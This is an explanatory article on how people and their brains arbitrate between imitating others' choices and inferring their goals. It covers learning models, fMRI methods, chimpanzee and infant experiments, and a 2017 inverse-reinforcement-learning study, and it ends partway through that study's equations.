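# Copying actions or inferring goals: how people and their brains choose when they learn by watching others

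## What can be learned from watching someone choose

Observational learning means learning what to do by watching someone else do it, without first trying the options oneself. Psychologists and neuroscientists usually distinguish at least two strategies. In imitation, the observer repeats the choices of the person she watches, called the demonstrator. In goal emulation, she works out what the demonstrator is after and chooses whatever best obtains it. The two strategies often lead to the same choice, so studying how people switch between them, a process researchers call arbitration, requires situations where the strategies lead to different choices.

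A newcomer to an office has lunch once a week with a colleague who knows the local restaurant. Most weeks the colleague orders the seafood platter. Once, when the platter was unavailable, she chose the chicken pie over the steak. Today the platter is unavailable again, and the choice is between the pie and a fish soup that is new to the menu. If the newcomer copies her, he will order the pie, since it is the only available dish she has ever chosen. But if he considers why she kept ordering the platter, he will probably conclude that seafood is the best choice here and order the soup.

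### Actions, goals and rewards

Copying takes very little information. The observer has to see which option the demonstrator takes, and what she stores is a leaning towards that option with no reason attached. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, point out that an imitator learns nothing about the environment except what the demonstrator tends to do in it. That is fine while the two want the same things. If their tastes are opposed, copying leads straight to the worst option, and if none of the demonstrator's past choices is available it gives no guidance at all. (The imitation at issue is the copying of choices, not of movements. In the experiments of *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, observers learned which option the demonstrator had picked without seeing her hand move.)

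Goal emulation uses the same observed actions, plus knowledge of which options the demonstrator had and what each tends to yield. Seeing a diner order the platter is informative if the pie was also available, but not if the kitchen had nothing else. The observer stores a belief about the diner's goal, which she can apply to dishes she hasn't seen anyone order, such as a soup. The strategy fails when a choice fits several goals equally well, or when the options are so alike that knowing the goal hardly helps in choosing between them.

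In a third strategy, vicarious reward learning, the observer learns from the rewards that someone else receives. The newcomer sees the colleague enjoy the first mouthful and values the dish more highly, as if she had eaten it herself. She stores a value for each option without inferring a goal or building a model of the menu. She has to see the rewards, however, and the strategy works well only if her tastes resemble the colleague's. The two brain-imaging studies at the centre of this research, from 2017 and 2020, hid the demonstrator's rewards from the observer so that this strategy could not produce the results.

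Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025), in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, start from the view that imitation is easy but rough, while emulation is accurate but laborious because it requires a causal model of the task and a further inference. They also give two reasons to doubt this view. Some experiments suggest that people automatically work out what others have in mind, even when it is irrelevant to their own task. And apes and monkeys mostly emulate, while faithful imitation seems to be a human speciality. The second reason is probably weaker than it sounds, because comparisons between species often use the two terms differently. The imitation that sets humans apart reproduces the fine detail of an action, which may well be hard, whereas remembering which of three options somebody took is easy. "Emulation" in research on apes also does not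 always involve inferring a goal.

### Several meanings of "emulation"

*The direct perception hypothesis* (Froese and Leavens, 2014) defines emulation, as the term is used in animal research, as bringing about the same result by means other than those observed. Researchers disagree about whether the animal has to understand the goal. Under the original proposal it does not, since an ape that has seen a result can try to produce it without knowing what the demonstrator intended. Later evidence from infants and from chimpanzees raised among humans suggests that some emulation does involve understanding the goal. Animal researchers also tend to reserve "imitation" for copying the means with an understanding of the goal, and to call copying without that understanding "mimicry". By that standard, most of what is called imitation in the imaging studies would be mimicry.

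The imaging studies use "emulation" to mean inferring the demonstrator's goal. *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020) uses the word this way, and an emulator in this sense may make exactly the same choice as the demonstrator. In an example from *Watch and Learn*, Caltech's press account of that study, someone watches another person open a safe, notices the valuables inside, and later cuts the safe open with a saw. This example combines the two senses of "emulation", because the observer infers the goal and also uses a new means to reach it.

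In a recent review, *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, Morishita and Suzuki (2026) use "emulation" in a third sense, to mean learning from the rewards that others receive. They call goal inference "higher-order emulation". So when they report that people who like to learn from adventurous partners rely more on emulation, the finding is about learning from rewards, not inferring goals.

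From here on, emulation means inferring the demonstrator's goal and choosing what serves it. Imitation means repeating the demonstrator's choice without inferring why she made it. Neither term includes learning from visible rewards.

### The arithmetic of learning and choosing

The simplest learning rule comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of how trial and error shapes choice. A learner holds a value $V$ for an option, observes what happens, and moves $V$ part of the way towards it:

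$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha \, (\text{observed} - V_{\text{old}})$$

The bracket is the prediction error, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and a starting value of 0, three successive outcomes of 1 take $V$ to 0.3, then 0.51, then about 0.66. With $\alpha = 1$, $V$ depends only on the latest observation of the option. *Developmental Changes in Learning* (2017) describes learning from observed rewards in this form, with the demonstrator's reward in place of the learner's own. If the demonstrator's action replaces the reward, the bracket becomes an action prediction error, the difference between what she did and what the observer expected her to do. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty first modelled imitation this way in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (2019),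 the preprint of the 2020 study.

Goals call for something else, because the observer has to weigh competing explanations of the same act. Bayes' rule starts from the probability of each goal before the choice (the prior), multiplies it by the probability of the choice if that were the goal (the likelihood), and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{choice}) = \frac{P(\text{choice} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{g} P(\text{choice} \mid g)\,P(g)}$$

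Suppose the newcomer thinks the colleague is equally likely to want seafood or a big meal. Someone who wants seafood would choose the platter over the pie nine times in ten, and someone who wants a big meal would do so three times in ten. One platter order gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for seafood and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for a big meal, which rescale to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. A second platter order raises the probability of seafood to 0.90. If the demonstrator never makes a mistake, as in the 2020 task, the likelihoods are all 0 or 1, so each choice either rules out a goal or leaves it possible.

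The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one observation has moved these beliefs:

$$D = \sum_{g} P_{\text{after}}(g)\,\log_2 \frac{P_{\text{after}}(g)}{P_{\text{before}}(g)}$$

The first platter order shifts the newcomer's beliefs by 0.19 bits and the second by 0.10, because the newcomer already partly expects it. If the colleague now chose the pie over the platter, the probability of seafood would drop from 0.90 to 0.56, a shift of 0.55 bits. In *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, a commentary on the 2020 study, Gonzalez and Chang describe this quantity as a degree of surprise. The imaging studies look for it in the brain as the goal update signal.

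None of this covers how a person acts on what she has learned, and people do not always take the option they value most. The softmax rule turns a difference in value into a probability of choosing:

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V_{\text{left}} - V_{\text{right}})}}$$

When the left option is better by 0.5, a person with $\beta = 2$ chooses it 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 10$ chooses it more than 99% of the time. A person with $\beta = 0$ chooses it 50% of the time, however much better it is.

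Ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards to learn which actions to take, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL), which artificial-intelligence researchers developed, infers the rewards that would explain observed actions. A human observer faces two unknowns, what the demonstrator wants and what each option yields, and must know something about one to infer the other. In Collette and colleagues' task, participants knew the demonstrator's tastes in food and had to infer what each slot machine dispensed. In the 2020 task, participants could see what the machines contained and had to infer which prize the demonstrator wanted. Both inferences are inverse RL, but only the second is goal emulation in the strict sense.

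### Choosing between models

Each strategy, written as a mathematical model, assigns a probability to every choice a participant made. To fit a model, researchers adjust its free parameters, such as $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to make the participant's actual choices as probable as possible. Extra parameters nearly always improve the fit, even if they don't correspond to anything in the participant's head, so researchers have to correct for them when comparing models.

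One remedy is to test the model on people whose choices were not used to fit it. Charpentier and colleagues divided 30 participants into five groups of six, estimated average parameters from 24 people, and counted how many of the other six people's choices the model predicted correctly. They did this for each group in turn, then repeated the procedure for 100 different groupings. Because there were two options, random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

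The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes parameters directly. It equals $k \ln n - 2 \ln L$, where $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of choices and $L$ the probability of the data under the best-fitting parameters. A lower BIC is better. With 80 choices, each added parameter adds about 4.4 to the penalty, so it lowers the BIC only if it raises $\ln L$ by more than about 2.2. A group-level version, the iBIC, averages over each participant's plausible parameter values instead of using only the best-fitting ones.

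Exceedance probability is the probability that one model is more common in the population than any other in the comparison, assuming that different people may follow different models. A value of 0.95 means a 95% probability that the model is the most common, not that 95% of people follow it. Only a modest majority could follow the model, if the data are clear enough that the majority exists.

All of these measures rank only the models that researchers include. Two models can also behave so similarly that ranking them means little, so Collette and colleagues generated artificial choices from each model and checked that the comparison identified the model that had produced them.

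### From a model to a brain signal

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen across the brain every second or so. Model-based fMRI asks whether those changes follow a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as the shift in an observer's beliefs about a goal. The procedure in the 2020 study is typical:

1. Participants do the task in the scanner, and the researchers fit the candidate models to their choices.
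2. They run the winning model through the exact sequence of events that each participant saw. This yields a number for every trial, for example the Kullback–Leibler divergence after each of the demonstrator's choices.
3. They place those numbers at the moments when the events happened, and blur them in time to match the sluggish response of blood flow.
4. At each small cube of brain tissue (a voxel) they regress the measured signal on this predicted series, alongside rival series that compete to explain the same variation.
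5. They test whether the resulting coefficients differ from zero across participants, either in regions chosen beforehand or over the whole brain with a correction for the huge number of tests.

A positive result shows that activity in a region rises and falls with the model's quantity. It does not show that the region computes the quantity, or that the participant would choose differently without it. To show that, researchers have to interfere with the region. *Causal involvement of dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in learning the predictability of observable actions* (2024) used magnetic pulses to dampen a frontal area and found that observational learning changed. The activity could also reflect some other quantity that changes in step with the model's. In the 2020 task, as Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge, observers were least sure what to choose on the trials where the inference was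 hardest, so a signal that follows certainty might partly follow how easy the inference was.

The blood-oxygen signal is also an imperfect measure of neuronal activity. Active neurons use more oxygen, but blood flow usually rises by more than they need, and the scanner detects the surplus. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* (2026) describes the origin of decreases in the signal as unclear, because many seem to reflect inhibition but some may come from large increases in neuronal activity. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reported that the signal can move in the opposite direction from oxygen use. *Task-evoked deactivations* (2026) found that glucose consumption rose during a task in parts of the prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex where the signal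 stayed flat or fell, so a flat signal is poor evidence that a region was inactive.

Small samples make null results even weaker evidence. Gonzalez and Chang cite an estimate that neuroimaging studies have a statistical power of about 8%, meaning they detect a real effect about one time in twelve. Two independent studies with that power would both detect the effect less than 1% of the time. A given study's power may be much higher, but a finding that fails to replicate in a second small sample may still be real.

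### The brain regions

Six brain areas come up repeatedly. Earlier work had linked each of them to something relevant, and researchers chose many of the target regions in the imaging studies on that basis.

| Region | Where it lies | Earlier associations |
|---|---|---|
| Temporoparietal junction (TPJ) | Above and behind the ear, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet | Working out what others intend; also directing attention |
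| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC) | Upper part of the inner face of the frontal lobe | Inferring other people's intentions and traits |
| Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (vlPFC) | Lower outer side of the frontal lobe | Tracking which of two ways of learning from one's own experience is more reliable |
| Orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) | Underside of the frontal lobe, above the eyes | The value of rewards |
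| Pre-supplementary motor area (preSMA) | Top of the inner face of the frontal lobe, in front of the areas that control movement | Preparing actions |
| Striatum | Deep beneath the cortex | Reward prediction errors |

The TPJ and dmPFC belong to the mentalizing network, which is active when people think about other minds. Researchers in this field usually compare it with the mirror system, motor and parietal areas that respond both when a person performs an action and when she watches someone else perform it. This response makes the mirror system an obvious candidate for the basis of imitation, although *Seven computations of the social brain* (2021) notes that researchers still debate how to interpret it.

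Each of these regions responds to more than one thing. *Social learning in humans and other animals* (Gariépy, Watson and colleagues, 2014) links the TPJ to attention as well as to social thought, so activity there might mean only that the demonstrator did something worth looking at. The striatum responds reliably to errors in predicting one's own rewards, but Morishita and Suzuki describe the evidence on other people's rewards as mixed, because some studies found a response and a meta-analysis did not. In *Observational reinforcement learning in children and young adults* (2024), even the dmPFC, the most "social" of the frontal areas, responded when outcomes during observational learning were worse than predicted. Activity in the dmPFC alone therefore doesn't show that someone is inferring a goal, and the argument has to rest on how closely the signal follows the model from trial to trial.

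## From puzzle boxes to brain signals, to 2014

Researchers studied the difference between copying actions and copying goals long before anyone described either with an equation. Primatologists wanted to know whether apes learn to use a tool by repeating what they have seen, or by noticing that it works and finding their own way to use it. Psychologists asked a similar question about infants. Both groups included a useless or peculiar step in a demonstration and checked whether observers repeated it. An observer who copies actions will probably keep the step, while one who only wants the result has no reason to.

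### The clear box and the opaque box

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, built two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one was clear and the other opaque. An animal could get food from the bottom of a tube inside by opening a door at the front and reaching in with a metal rod. The box also had a hole in the top, covered by a bolt, but a barrier inside stopped any rod pushed through it. A human demonstrator first poked the rod into the top hole, then opened the front door and fetched the food. Anyone watching the clear box could see that poking the rod into the top hole achieved nothing. The food tube was black in both boxes, so the animals could not see the food and aim for it.

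The observers were 12 young wild-born chimpanzees at a sanctuary on an island in Lake Victoria. Each watched three demonstrations before its first try, and one more before each of two further tries. After a 20- to 30-minute break, it did the same with the other box. Half the chimpanzees started with the opaque box and half with the clear one. Horner and Whiten then repeated the experiment with 16 children aged three and four, who fished for a sticker instead of food. The table gives the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

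| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that began with the opaque box copied the useless pokes, and mostly dropped them once they could see inside. The difference appeared on the first try with each box, so they had not learned by trial and error which steps mattered. In two later tests, they usually chose a rake that would touch the food rather than one that would miss it (a median of 80% correct), and reachable food rather than food behind a transparent barrier (75%). They knew enough about tools and barriers to see why the top hole was useless.

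When the chimpanzees that began with the clear box moved to the opaque one, they could no longer see what the rod did, yet they mostly left the top hole alone, as if they remembered that it was useless. If so, copying depends on what an observer knows about the causes, and not only on what it can see at the time. But the evidence is weak. Three of these six animals poked the top hole more often in the opaque box, and the other three did not change. With only three animals changing, the statistical test could not have reached significance, whatever the size or direction of the changes.

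Even the chimpanzees that dropped the useless steps tended to open the front door the way the demonstrator had. The door could be lifted or slid, and chimpanzees that had watched someone lift it lifted it 96% of the time, compared with 33% for those that had watched someone slide it. Horner and Whiten took this as a sign that the animals were copying actions. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* (2010) points out that such tests have a weakness, because different actions usually produce different results. A chimpanzee that lifts the door may be copying the movement of the demonstrator's hand or the movement of the door.

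The children copied the useless pokes with both boxes. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying, and were eager to show her how well they could do it. In the main experiment she therefore told each child to do whatever was needed to get the sticker and left the room, but this made no difference. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) used a different procedure and found a similar contrast: chimpanzees mainly reproduced results, and children often reproduced actions. Both species watched a human in Horner and Whiten's experiment, though, so only the children were learning from their own species. Comparing how the same chimpanzees handled the two boxes avoids this problem.

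### The head touch

In the most famous experiment on infants, which Andrew Meltzoff reported in 1988, 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and switch on a lamp with her forehead. A week later, about two thirds of them used their own heads to switch it on, and none of the infants who hadn't seen the demonstration did. The copying is odd because pressing the lamp by hand is much easier.

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király repeated the experiment in 2002 with one change. The adult pretended to be cold and wrapped herself in a blanket. For 14 infants, she held the blanket closed with both hands, so she had to touch the lamp with her head. For another 13, she left her hands free but still used her head. Of the infants who saw her with her hands free, 69% later touched the lamp with their heads, compared with only 21% of those who saw her holding the blanket.

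Gergely, Bekkering and Király called this rational imitation. On their account, infants expect people to reach their goals by the most efficient means available. If the adult's hands are full, using her head makes sense, but the infant's hands are free, so the infant has no reason to copy her. If the adult's hands are free, she must have some reason for using her head that the infant can't see, so the action seems worth trying.

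On this reading, the lamp and puzzle-box experiments both suggest that copying is a fallback for an observer who cannot tell why someone did something. The chimpanzees dropped a step when they could see that it had no effect, and the infants dropped one when they could see that it made sense only in the adult's situation. Both copied the step more when they lacked this information. This is already close to the idea that people rely on goal inference when it gives a clear answer and otherwise imitate.

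The evidence from infants is shakier than it first looked. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely, who include two of the three researchers who proposed the original explanation, admit that it could not be proved wrong as first stated. Infants counted as rational whether they copied the head touch or left it out. They also had a better method available, since all of them used their hands as well, typically before their heads.

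Király and colleagues proposed that infants' copying depends on whether the adult is communicating with them. In their first experiment, with 69 infants, the adult either made eye contact with the infant and called her name, or performed the same actions without looking at or speaking to her. Infants copied more when the adult's hands were free than when they were full, but only if she had addressed them (p = 0.018, against p = 0.489 when she had not). On this view, called natural pedagogy, an infant takes eye contact and speech as a sign that she is about to see something worth learning, even if its point is obscure. But communication was not enough by itself. In a second experiment, the adult addressed the infant but stopped her head two centimetres short of the lamp, which stayed dark, and far fewer infants copied her.

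Of the 28 infants in the first experiment who copied the adult, only three began by touching the lamp with their foreheads, as the adult had. Ten used their mouths, four their noses and three a cheek, while the other eight only brought their heads close. Király and colleagues conclude that the infants had learned a sub-goal, to touch the lamp with the head, and found their own ways to do it. The same behaviour therefore counts as imitation if we describe the adult's action as a head touch, but as emulation if we describe it as a forehead touch.

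Other explanations don't require infants to consider the adult's reasons at all. Paulus, Hunnius, Vissers and Bekkering (who also co-authored the 2002 study) argued in 2011 that infants copy movements that their own bodies can easily match. An infant leaning towards a lamp has to prop herself up with her hands on the table. On this account, she should copy most when the adult's hands are on the table too, whether or not they are free. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) describes Paulus and colleagues' test, in which the adult rested each hand on a ball on the table. Her hands were occupied, but this condition and the one with free hands produced the most copying. The 2017 study found that infants could imitate a new action from memory, but it found no evidence that they were reasoning about it.

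*Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) argues that the blanket simply distracted infants. It replicated the original difference, with 71% of infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 29% when they were full. But when infants were already familiar with the scene, 73% copied the head touch even though the adult's hands were full.

Neither alternative explains why the difference disappeared when the adult ignored the infants, since her posture and the blanket were the same. The 2002 result has been easy to reproduce, but it is weak evidence that infants consider an adult's reasons. The chimpanzees' change of behaviour supports the general idea better, although that experiment was small. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* (2016) describes the evidence that apes copy tool use "rationally" as limited and mostly from chimpanzees raised among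 humans. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees met people every day, though this probably affected them less than growing up in a human home would have.

### Children who copy what they know is useless

The children with the clear box kept poking the top hole, which suggests that copying is not only a fallback. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and it is common. Froese and Leavens mention a three-year-old who watched someone twist a useless pin 16 times and then twisted it 161 times himself. Five-year-olds over-imitate more consistently than three-year-olds, so children don't simply grow out of it. Researchers have found it in several cultures.

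One explanation is that children assume a hidden cause. An adult who deliberately does something to an unfamiliar object probably knows what she is doing, so a child may conclude that the step has an effect the child can't see. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (2017), which found that boys copied irrelevant actions more than girls did, calls this the causal confusion account. If it is right, over-imitation is not an exception, because a child who doesn't trust her own understanding of a clear box is in much the same position as one who can't see inside it. But children can often pick out the irrelevant steps and call them silly, and they keep copying them even after someone has told them not to. Király and colleagues also cite an experiment in which preschoolers copied steps they had already found to be unnecessary.

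Those preschoolers seemed to treat the steps as a rule for how to do the task. Other children have explained themselves similarly, saying things like "I had to do it how they showed me". They protest when somebody else leaves out the useless step, even after seeing that the task works without it. This is much easier to explain if they believe the step is part of the correct way to do the task than if they believe it is needed for the task to work. Much of what children have to learn is like this. For example, eating with a fork is harder than eating with one's fingers, so a child who dropped every inefficient step would never learn table manners.

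A third possibility is affiliation, meaning that children copy people to be like them or to be liked by them. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation. The children in Horner and Whiten's study copied while alone in the room, and typically put the bolt and the door back before calling the experimenter, which hid the evidence of what they had done. *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) reports that children and adults over-imitated when they did not know they were in an experiment, and that this did not depend on social interaction. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), children watched someone clap, move a lever and tap a rod against her palm before using the rod to take a marble out of a clear box. At first they copied a nasty model as much as a kind one, and they preferred the kind one only once they knew more than one way to get the marble. Liking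 may therefore affect whose method a child chooses more than whether she copies useless steps.

The explanation based on norms fits this evidence best, but several causes may well operate together, and all of them leave room for children to think about what the demonstrator means to do. Horner and Whiten mention an earlier study in which three-year-olds left out a useless step if the demonstrator had said "Oops" after it, so they were not copying blindly. A child who pokes the top hole may have inferred that the adult's goal is to get the sticker in the proper way, and that poking the hole is part of doing so. Puzzle boxes are therefore a poor way to tell imitation from goal inference in humans, because the way of doing the task may be part of the goal.

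### Two prediction errors

None of these experiments measured how an observer's expectations change from one observation to the next. In 2010 Christopher Burke and colleagues tried to measure this with fMRI, using the prediction errors of reinforcement learning. *Neural Mechanisms of Observational Learning* (Kang, Pineda Hernández and Mei, 2021) describes the task. A participant watched another player choose between two abstract pictures, then chose between the same two. One picture led to a good outcome (winning a reward or avoiding a punishment) 80% of the time. In some trials she saw the other player's choice and its outcome, in others she saw only his choice, and in a third condition she learned entirely from her own results.

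Burke and colleagues used separate prediction errors for the other player's choices and results. If the observer thinks there is a 70% chance that he will take the left picture and he takes it, the action prediction error for that picture is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If he takes the other picture, the error for the left one is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. If she expects an 80% chance that he will receive a reward of 1 and he gets nothing, the outcome prediction error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. She can learn to imitate him from action errors, while outcome errors drive vicarious reward learning. When she can't see his results, she has only the action errors to learn from.

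The action error correlated with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, and the outcome error correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the lobe's inner face. This was good evidence that observers can learn differently from another person's choices than from that person's rewards.

The task could not provide evidence about goal emulation, because it gave observers no goal to work out. The observer and the other player both wanted good outcomes, and the same picture was better for both. Observers would pick the same picture whether they repeated the other player's choice or reasoned that the other player had probably found the better picture.

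Other imaging work suggested that learning by watching has much in common with learning by doing. Kang and colleagues review experiments by Monfardini and colleagues in which people learned which way to move a joystick when a picture appeared, either by trial and error or by watching videos of someone else. Both ways of learning activated much the same frontal, parietal, striatal and cerebellar areas. Some areas, including the posterior medial frontal cortex and the anterior insula, responded more to another person's mistakes than to the participant's own. This overlap made it reasonable to look to individual learning for ideas about how people choose between strategies.

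### Habits, plans and reliability

People who learn from their own rewards also seem to have more than one strategy. In model-free learning, which resembles habit, a person repeats actions that were rewarded before, without considering why. In model-based learning, which resembles planning, she uses what she knows about how the task works to predict the result of each action, and picks the action with the best one.

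A task in *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) can distinguish planners from model-free learners. Each trial offers one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple planet. Each planet gives between 0 and 9 points, and the amount drifts over time. Suppose a player takes the red-planet ship from the first pair, earns 8 points, and is then offered the second pair. A planner knows that one of these ships also goes to the red planet, and takes it. A purely model-free learner has learned only about the first ship, so the 8 points don't affect the choice between the second pair.

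Most people do some of both, and researchers describe the mixture with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$Q_{\text{net}} = w\,Q_{\text{model-based}} + (1 - w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}$$

Here $Q$ is the value that each strategy gives an option. If planning gives the red-planet ship a value of 8 and habit gives it 3, a person with $w = 0.8$ values it at 7, and a person with $w = 0.2$ values it at 4.

In 2014 Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty proposed that this weight changes from moment to moment, according to how reliable each strategy's predictions have recently been. A strategy that keeps predicting correctly gains control, and one that keeps making errors loses it. For the model-free strategy the errors concern rewards, and the model keeps a running average $\Omega$ of their size, ignoring whether they were good or bad surprises:

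$$\Omega_{\text{new}} = \Omega_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(|\text{reward prediction error}| - \Omega_{\text{old}})$$

$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\Omega}{\text{largest possible error}}$$

The rate $\eta$ sets how quickly old errors lose influence. If the largest possible error is 40 points, the reliability is 0.75 when recent errors have averaged 10 points and 0.25 when they have averaged 30.

The model-based strategy predicts where an action will lead, so it makes a different sort of error. Lee and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate its reliability from how often these predictions had recently been close to correct and how certain that estimate was. The weight then shifts gradually towards whichever strategy is more reliable. To make the reliabilities vary, the researchers changed how predictably actions led to their results and whether participants had to collect one particular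 kind of token or could collect any.

Activity in the lower lateral prefrontal cortex (the vlPFC) and in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, tracked the reliability of both strategies and the comparison between them, as one would expect of regions that help to divide control. Lee and colleagues also found that these regions were more negatively coupled with areas that carry model-free values when planning guided behavior. They suggested that the brain arbitrates by suppressing habits to allow planning, which would make habit the default.

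Reliability probably isn't the only thing that sets the weight. Planning takes effort, and people might avoid it even when it predicts well, if habit earns nearly as much. Held and colleagues list earlier studies in which mental load, stress and larger rewards all changed how much people planned. The effect of rewards in particular suggests that people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes, since larger rewards don't make predictions more accurate.

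Their own experiment, with 140 students, tested whether people learn this balance from experience. For 125 trials, one group usually saw the same pair of spaceships as on the trial before, so habit was good enough. The other group usually saw the pairs alternate, so it helped to know that both pairs lead to the same planets. Both groups then played another 125 trials in which repetition and alternation were equally common. The group that had mostly seen alternation planned more, with an average planning weight of 0.79 against 0.67.

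This doesn't rule out an explanation based on reliability. When the pairs alternate, a habit learner's value for a ship is often out of date by the time she sees it again, so her errors are larger, and a mechanism that tracks them would also shift towards planning. But both groups faced the same mixture of trials in the second half, so they should have converged if only recent errors mattered. The lasting difference suggests that people had learned how much planning was worth doing in their situation. The evidence is modest, though, because the difference appeared in the fitted weights (with a one-sided test) but not in a direct analysis of how often players returned to a planet after a good or bad result.

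The two strategies may also be hard to tell apart. Held and colleagues acknowledge that a person who plans with a mistaken idea of how the task works can look like someone acting from habit. The same problem could affect any attempt to measure imitation, since an observer who infers the wrong goal may make the same choice as one who copies.

By 2014, researchers of individual learning had a model of how control passes from one strategy to another and had linked a brain region to it, but they had nothing comparable for learning from other people. In a review of social learning that year, Gariépy and colleagues named brain areas that respond to what others do and where they look, but wrote that it was almost completely unknown how these combine to guide a decision about where to find food. Horner and Whiten had shown that chimpanzees may stop copying once they can see how a box works, but nobody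 had yet tested what determines whether a learner imitates or emulates on each choice. Nor had anyone tested whether people track the reliability of what they learn from others, as they seem to track the reliability of their own habits and plans.

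## 2017: testing goal inference against imitation in the brain

In 2017 Collette and colleagues, including John O'Doherty from the 2014 work on habits and plans, tested whether people infer hidden rewards from someone else's choices at all. This was useful to know before studying how people switch between copying and inference. In their task, copying the demonstrator could leave the observer with food she disliked. They compared inverse RL, an idea from artificial intelligence, with several kinds of imitation, first as explanations of observers' choices and then of their brain activity.

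### The slot machine task

Each participant first ranked ten foods by choosing between pairs of them. The researchers used the ranking to build two demonstrators, one with tastes very similar to the participant's and one with roughly opposite tastes. In the scanner, the participant watched one of them choose between pairs of foods until she had learned what that demonstrator liked. Every participant could later rank the foods as each demonstrator would, and could say which one had tastes like her own.

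She then watched the same man play three slot machines. Each machine could dispense any of three foods (his favourite, one he liked moderately and his least favourite) in fixed proportions, which differed between machines and which neither of them knew. On each trial the computer offered two of the three machines. In 100 trials she watched him choose, knowing that he would see which food came out and she would not. In another 50 she chose for herself, again without seeing the result. At the end, the researchers picked one of her own choices at random and gave her a food drawn according to that machine's proportions. She had to stay for another half hour, during which she could eat it. She did the food lesson and the slot machine game once with each demonstrator.

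The demonstrators, called Franky and Andrew, were computer simulations, although participants saw what looked like live video of a man playing. Each simulation started with no information about the machines. Its favourite food was worth 3, its second favourite 2 and its least favourite 1. It learned the value of each machine from prediction errors and chose between machines using the softmax rule. Both simulations used the same settings, so they were equally good players. The researchers recruited 50 people and excluded seven because of head movement or technical problems, which left 43.

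Suppose the demonstrator loves olives and hates chocolate, while the observer has the opposite tastes. If the demonstrator keeps returning to one machine, an observer who copies him will probably end up with olives. An observer who thinks about why he likes that machine will conclude that it dispenses a lot of olives, and avoid it. With a demonstrator who shares the observer's tastes, both strategies lead to the machine with the most chocolate.

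Even the dissimilar demonstrator doesn't completely separate the strategies, because an observer could do the opposite of whatever he does without thinking about food. To rule this out, Collette and colleagues had to compare detailed models of the choices.

### Inferring what the machines dispense

The full inverse RL model starts from a table of probabilities, $\Delta$, with a row for each machine and a column for each food. The true entries are unknown, so the model describes beliefs about each row with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of proportions. The distribution works like a running count of each food. If every count starts at 1, the expected proportions are 1/3 each. If olives then come out, the counts become 2, 1 and 1, and the expected proportions become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

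The demonstrator sees the foods, so he can update his counts directly. He values each machine by combining the expected proportions $\bar\Delta$ with his tastes $v_a$:

$$V = \bar\Delta \, v_a$$

For the machine above, this gives 1/2 × 3 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 2.25. The softmax rule then gives the probability that he will choose each machine.

The observer works backwards from his choices. She considers a sequence of foods that he might have received, works out what he would have believed after each one, and calculates how likely he would then have been to choose as he did. If he keeps going back to a machine, she gives more weight to sequences in which it gave him olives than to those in which it gave him chocolate, because they explain his choices better. She averages over all the possible sequences to form her own beliefs about the machines. She then replaces his tastes with hers, $V_{\text{self}}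 = \bar\Delta \, v_{\text{self}}$, so the machine full of olives goes from best to worst.

With three foods and 100 observed choices, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible sequences. This is far too many to calculate, so Collette and colleagues did not fit the full model to anyone's choices. They fitted a shortcut, in which each choice multiplies the expected proportions by three constants:

$$\bar\Delta(\text{chosen}, i) \leftarrow \epsilon_i \, \bar\Delta(\text{chosen}, i)$$

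$$\bar\Delta(\text{unchosen}, i) \leftarrow \epsilon_{4-i} \, \bar\Delta(\text{unchosen}, i)$$

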